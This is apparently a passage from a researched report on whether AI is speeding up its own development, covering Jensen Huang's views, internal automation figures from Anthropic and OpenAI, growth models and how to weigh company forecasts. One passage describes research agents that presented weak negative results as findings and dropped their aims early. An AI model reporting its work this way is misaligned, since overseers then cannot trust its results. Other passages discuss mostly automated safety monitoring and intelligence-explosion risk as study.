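In the Fridman interview, Huang gave an example about data centres that also shows why using AI to build better AI might not lead to runaway progress. If calculation takes up half of a program's running time, making it a million times faster only doubles the program's speed, because the other half takes as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Now suppose that 90% of the time needed to produce a better AI model goes on work that AI could do instantly, and 10% goes on waiting for test runs to finish. New models would arrive ten times as fast, but the pace would not keep increasing. Someone who expects a runaway can reply that better AI would also shorten the test runs, so the argument depends on how much of the waiting AI can remove.

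Huang's reported case against "god AI" is less useful here. He said that no company believed it was anywhere near such a system, and that one might come "someday", perhaps on "biblical" or "galactic" scales of time. He also called a single all-purpose system controlled by one company or country "super unhelpful". But Good's intelligence explosion doesn't need an all-purpose system to start it, because a machine that knew nothing about proteins could still design a successor that did.

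Huang even expects one small part of the feedback loop to grow. Some researchers had feared that AI would stop improving when companies ran out of good human writing to train it on. Huang told Fridman that much of the training data would probably be synthetic, meaning generated by computers, including AI models.

### From "nobody knows" to 0%

In December 2025 Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that nobody "really knows" AI's endgame, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan* (2025). By July 2026 he was calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and urging Washington to ignore "science fiction", as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports.

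In September, CBS News asked Huang about claims by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that AI developers believe their technology could destroy humanity by the end of the decade. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes his reply that there was "a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world". Huang accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, but he wanted companies to deal with them through engineering and verification.

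Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argued that Huang's position had hardened. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, President Trump had phoned Huang on stage and called fear of AI a hoax. By Dina's account, Huang did not use the word himself and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. He told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it could.

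The contrast is weaker than Dina suggests. Axios covered the phone call on 14 September, only four days before Huang's CBS remarks came out, so the headline's "August" seems to be wrong. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reports that Huang agreed with Trump about the hoax, and quotes him telling the president "you saw through all of that". He could have said this without repeating the word "hoax", in which case both reports are right and he was already dismissive at the summit. He also told CBS that the industry should go "not faster than we should". Almost everyone in the dispute would accept that, since they disagree about how fast AI companies should go.

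The shift since December is larger. "Nobody knows" and "0% by 2030" don't strictly conflict, since someone can be unsure how AI will eventually turn out and still be confident about the next four years. But when Huang called the end of humanity nonsense in July, he wasn't reported as setting a time limit.

Dina also objected that zero is a strong claim, and that the AI companies themselves publish risk estimates and capability thresholds because they are uncertain. A person who literally assigns a probability of zero can't be persuaded otherwise by any later evidence. Huang probably meant that the risk was too small to worry about, since he had used "zero percent" just as loosely in March about agents building Nvidia. But the difference between small and zero matters a great deal for policy, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected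 deaths.

Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, asked Jensen Huang about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang answered that the number was "not grounded on science" and that a prediction isn't scientific just because a scientist made it. Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had called such figures a "wild guess" in August, because there isn't enough evidence to calculate them. The two men therefore agree that the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, but that also makes it too weak to support an estimate of 0%.

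Huang added that the doomsayers' track record was "horrible". This is a fair criticism of predictions that have already failed. But past failures can't show that a catastrophe will never happen, because nobody would be around to record a correct forecast of human extinction.

### Motives on both sides

Huang has become more suspicious of the people who issue warnings. On *No Priors* in January he asked why "PhDs of this and CEOs of that" described dystopias to governments, and whether they wanted regulations that would "suffocate startups". When the host asked if he was accusing them of that, he said he didn't know, and he granted that much of what they said was sensible. Ma (2026) reports that in the spring he blamed overconfident chief executives but thought that those who warn of an apocalypse are trying to be helpful. In September he told CBS that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons",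 though he still did not know what those reasons were.

His suggestions about those reasons are hard to reconcile. In July he said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". In September he said that they were "actually not asking for more laws" and wanted relief from existing ones. One policy could do both, such as a mild national law that replaced stricter state laws, but he would need to show that the companies want this. According to Scribner, he has also suggested that some of the talk is meant to bring business to cybersecurity firms.

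The companies he appears to have in mind include his own customers. Axios (2026) notes in a second account of the July interview that Nvidia is a major supplier to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei has called for the industry to slow development of its most capable models and for independent safety evaluators, and Hong reports that Altman has echoed him. If the industry adopted these proposals, AI companies might buy fewer chips.

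Critics have questioned Huang's own motives for the same reason. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) notes doubts about whether his optimism comes from running one of the world's most valuable companies. When CBS asked him about his commercial interests, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on offering safe products and services, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka kıyamet senaryoları gerçekçi değil, 2030'da dünyanın sonu gelmeyecek*, a Turkish report of the interview. That is a good reason for Nvidia to sell chips that work properly, but a weaker answer about AI in general, because a reliable chip can still run a dangerous model.

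Huang told Fridman that he spends every day shaping the beliefs of his board, managers and employees, and that most of GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, is about "manifesting a future", so that customers are ready for a product before it exists. Although he wants other people's predictions to rest on science, he uses his own partly to bring about what he predicts. Nordmann had similarly described Moore's law as a prediction that helps make itself come true.

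### Other chipmakers

Two other heads of chip companies explained the demand for AI in January 2026 without invoking a singularity. Lisa Su of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, said at the CES trade show that the world would need more than 10 yottaflops of computing within five years, about 100 times what it had in 2025. Ten yottaflops is 10²⁵ calculations per second, a tenth of Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains combined. Su was forecasting customers' demand for computing rather than the intelligence of machines.

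C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, was more anxious. He told investors he was nervous about whether the demand was real, because TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new capacity and equipment that year. He had asked the big cloud computing companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he was satisfied with what they showed him.

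## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The dispute over whether the singularity has begun is partly factual. Altman's gradual takeoff requires AI to be speeding up the work that produces better AI. Huang can call AI a very productive tool and the singularity "made up" only if that speed-up never becomes a runaway process. During 2026 the companies published figures on the speed-up, and outside researchers tried to test how much could be concluded from them. AI now clearly does a large part of the work, but it is harder to show that better models arrive sooner as a result, and harder still to show that each speed-up leads to another.

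### A growth equation

One short equation describes the loop behind Good's argument:

dI/dt = c · Iᵏ

Here I is the capability of AI systems, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent k measures how strongly capability affects further progress. If k is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and capability rises by the same amount every year. If k is 1, doubling the capability doubles the pace, which produces exponential growth. If k is 2, doubling the capability quadruples the pace.

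If capability starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, the equation puts capability after t years at (1 + 0.05t)² for k = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for k = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for k = 2.

| After | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With k = 0.5, the first doubling takes about eight years and the next almost twelve. With k = 1, every doubling takes about seven years. With k = 2, the first takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third fifteen months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit within a decade.

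This is only a model, and the physical limits that apply to Good's argument would take effect well before year ten. The exponent might also be above 1 while AI is improving something easy and drop below 1 when the easy improvements run out, which would produce a burst of progress and then a slowdown.

After one year the three columns differ by less than 1%, far less than the error in any measurement of AI's abilities, so no one could tell from the first year of the curve which of the three futures they were in. They couldn't infer k from fast progress either, because a company can also speed up progress by hiring more people and buying more chips.

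*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The threshold is 1, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. In this model, AI can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid below it. The paper also identifies properties of AI research that companies could measure, such as how well an improvement carries over into the next system.

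Experience in other fields suggests a low k. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more research, because ideas get harder to find and existing knowledge has not sped up discovery enough to compensate. AI research might be different because AI systems can do some of the research themselves, so k depends on how much they contribute.

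### How Anthropic counted Claude's share

Public tests of AI are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which requires a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic concluded that such results still can't be used to measure the speedup, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

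In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that had listed more than sixty tasks involved in building AI and scored each from 0 to 5 for automation. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is needed.

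Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher, but none was at level 5.

Anthropic drew its data from internal records, including Slack messages. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and an agent built on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. The researchers also compared these tasks with a set from January and found no growth in entirely new kinds of work done by people. This comparison was useful because staff who hand their old tasks to AI may take up new ones that the index would otherwise miss.

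The weakest point is that Claude helped grade its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. Even an impartial grader would struggle to tell level 3 from level 4, because the difference depends on how closely a person was directing the work.

The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. For example, if Claude needed correcting twice an hour on a set of tasks in February and a better model needs correcting only once a day, many of those tasks can move from level 3 to level 4 together, even though Claude was already doing most of the typing. The index then jumps while the engineers' time savings grow more gradually. The figures are good evidence that people at Anthropic delegate far more than they did, but they don't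 measure how much sooner the work gets done.

### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic made its claim, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

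By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people worked. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

Running time is a weak measure of output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a serious bug, and one researcher can start several agents on the same problem to see which does best. OpenAI concedes that its figures on code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

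Its data on completed tasks are more informative. An AI classifier assessed whether agents had done what researchers asked and estimated how long the work would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Those interventions can be reconciled with the claim about tasks lasting several days, because the definition allows for human direction and the six-month average includes older models. An agent that occasionally needs help can still be useful, just as a human intern who asks one question in an afternoon is. But a person has to remain available, and one person can answer only a limited number of agents.

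The division of labour is also uneven. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found growth in every category since January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. People still choose the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system. If those decisions are a small part of the work, AI will soon do most of it, but they may be the most important part because they may determine whether the rest is worth doing.

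### Two papers that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder part. Most tests of automated research give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run, and a program checks the result. These tests don't measure whether the agent can choose what to investigate or recognise when an approach has failed. Other projects send AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. The reviews are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that repeating the process with new reviewers would have led to the rejection of about half the accepted papers.

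Kirgis and colleagues instead found two research teams that had submitted good papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, credit for running experiments on graphics chips, and access to the open web. The teams then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

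Both reviewers rejected the result, giving it 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They rated its originality higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4, so the work wasn't merely a copy of earlier research. Their main complaints were that the choice of data and experiments followed no clear principle and that the evidence didn't support the conclusions.

The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented those results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They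 finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human authors spent months on the same questions and few people could write a NeurIPS paper in six days. But a person who ran out of time would normally have used the whole budget, and would probably have known the paper was not ready.

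The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans further tests. For now, the results fit OpenAI's account better than the word "researcher" would suggest, because the agents could do the work of a good intern but failed at the work of a supervisor.

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

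If the tasks Claude leads took up 26% of the time needed to develop a model, and Claude did them instantly, development would still take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of about 35%. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the total time. This is Amdahl's law again, the rule from computing that Huang applied to data centres. The true figure for Anthropic could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower, because Claude takes time to do the tasks it leads.

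Such a calculation makes Anthropic's own finding less surprising. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with that model in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Yet its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so most of the extra code evidently did not turn into extra progress. The finding still allows for a substantial speedup, since a company whose research was going 50% faster because of AI could truthfully report the same thing.

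The technology writer Ramez Naam reviewed the laboratories' charts that month and also found no explosion. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's classifier showed agents succeeding more often on the tasks the company's staff assign them, but this is a different measure, because researchers learn which jobs an agent can handle and assign it more of those.

Human review is one bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it, so checking now limits the pace of the work. The company could have AI do the checking too, as it largely does for safety monitoring. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them. This avoids a backlog, but it leaves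 people relying on AI to notice when AI goes wrong.

Limited computing power is harder to overcome. Researchers have to test an idea on chips before they know whether it works, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A thousand AI researchers would still have to share the same chips, though they might choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. One study tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, but its results were inconclusive.

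OpenAI's chips were already in demand last summer. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing that its researchers devoted to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. The researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing to other models within days, so they probably had more experiments waiting than they could run.

Better algorithms may also need bigger computers, because some improvements in training help only at very large scale. If AI discovered such improvements, developers might have to wait for new data centres to benefit from them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so the wait may depend on planning disputes as well as engineering.

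Other improvements have a fixed limit. If a program uses half of a chip's potential speed, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

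Cunningham and colleagues tried to put numbers on the loop. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and computing power. This is the case of k above 1. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, or how fast algorithms improve compared with the growth in research effort. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so they set this at 1.
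2. The effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability on Epoch's index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and put this effect at about 6.5. Making algorithms three times as efficient then adds about seven points to the score.
3. The effect of capability on research, or how much each extra point on the index adds to the research effort.

Nobody has measured the last of these. To meet the condition, each extra point must add at least 15% to research effort, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

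They checked whether that is realistic by comparing Opus 4.8 with a Claude model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. Early studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product a little under 0.6. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to pass the test.

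The 9% estimate is generous in one respect, because it accepts the staff's own reports. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in a report on risk. It objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people struggle to judge such things accurately. Also, when an engineer writes code four times as fast, the company's research as a whole does not speed up by the same amount.

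In other respects the calculation may be too pessimistic, because an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, enough to pass. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing.

The result is also sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. The paper cites several estimates of that speed, and substituting them into the same formula changes the threshold a great deal.

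| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | about 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | Initial training | about 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | about 14% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | about 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% a point would be more than enough to reverse the conclusion. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, companies are getting less progress for each unit of it, and the threshold rises. "Not yet" is therefore the best available answer, but the inputs are too uncertain to rule out the opposite.

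Even a self-sustaining loop might fall short of most people's idea of a singularity. AI could improve very quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making training more efficient, without getting much better at messier work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested roughly fit this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues consider this "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that an AI built to do well on tests might happen to find a method that helps everywhere, such as a way for models to keep learning after training.

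AI could also speed up its own development by the other route that Altman described in 2025, in which AI products attract money for more data centres. This is already happening, though building factories and data centres takes longer than changing a program. The new data centres would also supply research that is short of computing power, which could strengthen the faster software loop.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in a September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. In May, Clark had forecast a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its successor without people. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that by 2029 the combined growth of computing power and algorithms would become three times as fast, and a group of proven forecasters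 gave 8%. These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because Clark was forecasting automation and the others acceleration. AI could build its own successor and still take as long as people would, if both have to wait for the same chips.

### What would settle it

The most direct test would be an experiment in which a company randomly gave some research teams a newer model and left others with the old one, kept staff and computing equal, and compared how much each group had improved its algorithms after several months. This would measure the missing quantity in the calculation, but the company would have to withhold its best tool from some of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier way to address part of the problem, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would indicate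 whether a lack of researchers or a lack of computing is holding research back, although they would still be opinions.

Companies could also publish useful figures without running an experiment. The most valuable would be how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. If algorithms improved faster while spending on people and chips stayed level, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop. If AI's share of the work rose but progress did not speed up, that would suggest a bottleneck.

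On 5 November 2026, METR, an outside organization, published two reports after Anthropic gave it access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, which is more worrying than the company's own account.

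Readers can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything confidential, removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Competitors could use some of the same details that would show the public how fast AI research is moving, so fuller publication may depend on rules that apply to every company. Much of the material also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure what it showed overall.

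## What a company's endorsement adds to the evidence for a date

Staff at Anthropic, and presumably at other AI companies, know things about the pace of AI research that their companies will not publish. Outsiders who want to know when machines will surpass people therefore have to decide how much to trust what a company says. A chief executive who names a year may be passing on private knowledge, trying to sell something, or both.

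### Reasons to listen

The people who run an AI company see its models months before the public does. They also know which experiments failed, how much computing they have ordered and whether the last training run brought the usual improvement. This knowledge should make them better than outsiders at forecasting the next year or two. It helps them much less with a date like 2047, because they can't yet see the systems that will exist shortly before then.

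Engineers' judgement also has some value as evidence, at least in their own field. Mike Garner, for example, made an accurate forecast about silicon at Intel in 2008. Engineers agree much less about when computers will match the brain. When IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists and futurists in 2017, one answered 2029 and another "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017).

A company that spends billions on AI clearly takes it seriously, but the spending shows only the minimum confidence it must have. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and will return $20 billion if superhuman AI arrives by 2035, and nothing otherwise. A company that cares only about its average return should fund it at any probability above 5%. Most real projects also earn something if superhuman AI arrives late or never, as Arm did for SoftBank, so the minimum is often lower.

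If people inside AI companies knew that a transformation was close, their survey answers should differ from everyone else's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares employees of AI companies with academic economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year, modestly above the 2% in typical medium-run forecasts. This similarity is some evidence that employees of AI companies don't have private knowledge of an imminent transformation, though an employee could expect superhuman AI in 2028 and still think that hospitals, factories and laws would take a decade to adapt.

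### Reasons to discount

A near date is good for business in several ways. Customers who expect machines to overtake their staff within three years will buy AI sooner than those who expect it to take thirty. A near date can also lift the price of shares such as those OpenAI was preparing to sell. A researcher with two equal job offers may prefer the lab that claims to be building the last invention. A government that believes a decisive technology is close may help companies obtain land and electricity, or may pass safety rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

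A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an Effective Altruism Forum article, calls company heads "outrageously motivated" to give the shortest timelines possible, and points out that people don't take tobacco executives very seriously on the safety of tobacco. That comparison fits poorly, because tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI executives warn that theirs could be catastrophic. The commenter's other example, Musk's forecasts for Tesla and SpaceX, fits better because he was also making predictions about products he was selling. The commenter considers those forecasts usually far too optimistic.

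A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may well be right, but he would probably forecast it whether or not rain was likely, so people learn little about the weather from him.

### The arithmetic of an endorsement

A company's endorsement of a date adds little evidence that the date is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will surpass people by 2040, and a company then endorses that date. If the date is right, there is an 80% chance the company would endorse it, because its engineers would see the signs. If the date is wrong, there is still a 60% chance the company would endorse it, because doing so helps sales. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, the endorsement raises the person's estimate from 20% to only 25%.

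In 100 such cases the date would be right in 20, and the company would endorse it in 16 of them. It would be wrong in the other 80, and the company would endorse it in 48 of those. So 16 of the 64 endorsements would be correct, which is 25%. As a formula:

P(right | endorsed) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25

The company has a 0.8 probability of endorsing a correct date but a 0.6 probability of endorsing a wrong one, so its endorsement raises the estimate by only five percentage points. The speaker's fame and certainty matter only if they change the ratio between these probabilities.

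| What the company does | Probability if the date is right | Probability if it is wrong | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the date, as in the example | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Declines to endorse it, in the same example | 0.2 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Endorses it whatever its engineers see | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Endorses it mainly to distract from weak products | 0.5 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Endorses it although this costs the company money | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |

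When a company with every reason to endorse a date declines to, the estimate falls by nine points, more than an endorsement would have raised it. An endorsement can also lower the estimate, but only if companies are more likely to endorse wrong dates than right ones. Someone might believe this if they think companies talk about the distant future when their current products disappoint. Commercial interest alone justifies ignoring an endorsement, but not treating it as evidence against the date.

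Five endorsements like the one in the example would raise a probability of 20% to about 51% if the companies formed their views independently, which they rarely do. Rattner took his reasoning from Kurzweil, and the heads of AI companies read the same research, hire one another's staff and approach the same investors. If a second company endorses a date whenever the first one has, the second endorsement adds no evidence.

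Nobody has measured the 0.8 or the 0.6. To estimate them, researchers would need a long list of dates that companies endorsed or declined to endorse, and the outcomes. Very few of those dates have passed.

### Which statements go against interest?

American courts may admit a second-hand statement that went against the speaker's interest, because people seldom make up claims that harm them. The last row of the table applies the same reasoning. A company that sells programming courses would discourage its customers by telling shareholders that AI would replace most programmers within three years. It would seldom say this if it thought the forecast was wrong, so the statement would be meaningful evidence, even though such a company might well keep quiet about a forecast it believed.

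This is much harder to apply to the companies that make AI. If excitement about superhuman machines sells chips, Huang's dismissal of the singularity looks like a statement against interest and should lower people's estimates. But talk of such machines also invites restrictions that could cut his sales. If he worries more about regulation than about losing that excitement, his dismissal serves Nvidia and people can learn little from it.

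Amodei's call to slow the development of the most capable models raises the same difficulty. It could cost Anthropic sales, but it could also win the trust of cautious customers, attract researchers who worry about safety and encourage rules that hold back competitors. Outsiders can't see which of these incentives mattered most when the company's chief executive decided what to say.

Actions with a measurable cost are easier to interpret than statements. If a company delays a profitable product because it thinks the product is dangerously capable, analysts can estimate the lost revenue. But the delay is evidence about what that product can do now, and only indirectly about when machines will surpass people.

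### The record of AI forecasts

Researchers for the Singularity Institute searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI. Armstrong took the midpoint of a range, or the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If someone had predicted only superintelligence or only a partial AI, he used that date unchanged. This method turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, which makes his date comparable with the others but discards his uncertainty.

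The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this disagreement, because research on expertise shows that specialists tend to judge well when they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters of human-level AI had no such feedback, because nobody had built it. Armstrong and Sotala added that chief executives are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, even if they are brilliant in their own field.

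Many of the dates were also suspiciously convenient for the forecasters. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that a date two decades away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far off to be proved wrong during their current career.

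Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI for about the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor, named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Of the 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Grossman made a similar suggestion about Vinge, Kurzweil and Rattner in 2008. The law may be true of an individual, but it doesn't work as a general rule.

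Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' forecasts looked no different from amateurs', came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they had explained their reasoning for a given prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

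Armstrong then sorted the forecasters into four groups and counted the predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. These made up 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. After the correction, most groups still showed a preference for convenient distances, though the numbers are small. The corrected data no longer supported the claim that expertise makes no difference. These figures can't show which group is more accurate, since the event hasn't happened.

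AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, with 65 predictions left after duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries were removed. Age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait for AI (−0.017), which is further evidence against the Maes–Garreau law. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People may choose to work on AGI because they already think it is near, or they may come to think so because of what they learn in the field. Either could also be true of people who found AI companies.

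The most useful result for judging endorsements is that surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later than similar people gave in public. AI Impacts had expected something like this, because people with exciting opinions or strong agendas are more likely to volunteer a prediction, while surveys also reach people who would have kept quiet. The pattern may be old. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* discusses an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, in which 63 people gave more pessimistic answers than the six public predictions from before 1980.

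A company's endorsement is also a volunteered statement, but the evidence is too rough to justify adding ten years to any date a chief executive announces. About half of the surveys agreed with the comparable public statements, and the survey dates ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. The bias also comes from who chooses to speak, so it doesn't necessarily mean that any particular speaker has exaggerated.

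Armstrong and Sotala suggest a simpler safeguard for non-expert predictions, which is to imagine the same prediction coming from Warren Buffett, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If that changes how convincing it seems, the reader is responding to the name. Without the company names, the forecast by Intel's Rattner is Kurzweil's reasoning attached to a company anniversary, and the forecast for 2047 by SoftBank's Son is a count of transistors.

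### Sixty years of dates

Two bold company forecasts came shortly before the singularity claims of 2026. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei saying at Davos in 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. It also reports that in late 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

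| Speaker | Year stated | Year predicted | Distance in years | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | By 2000 | Up to 35 | A machine that far surpasses anyone's intellect |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | 12–37 | Greater-than-human intelligence |
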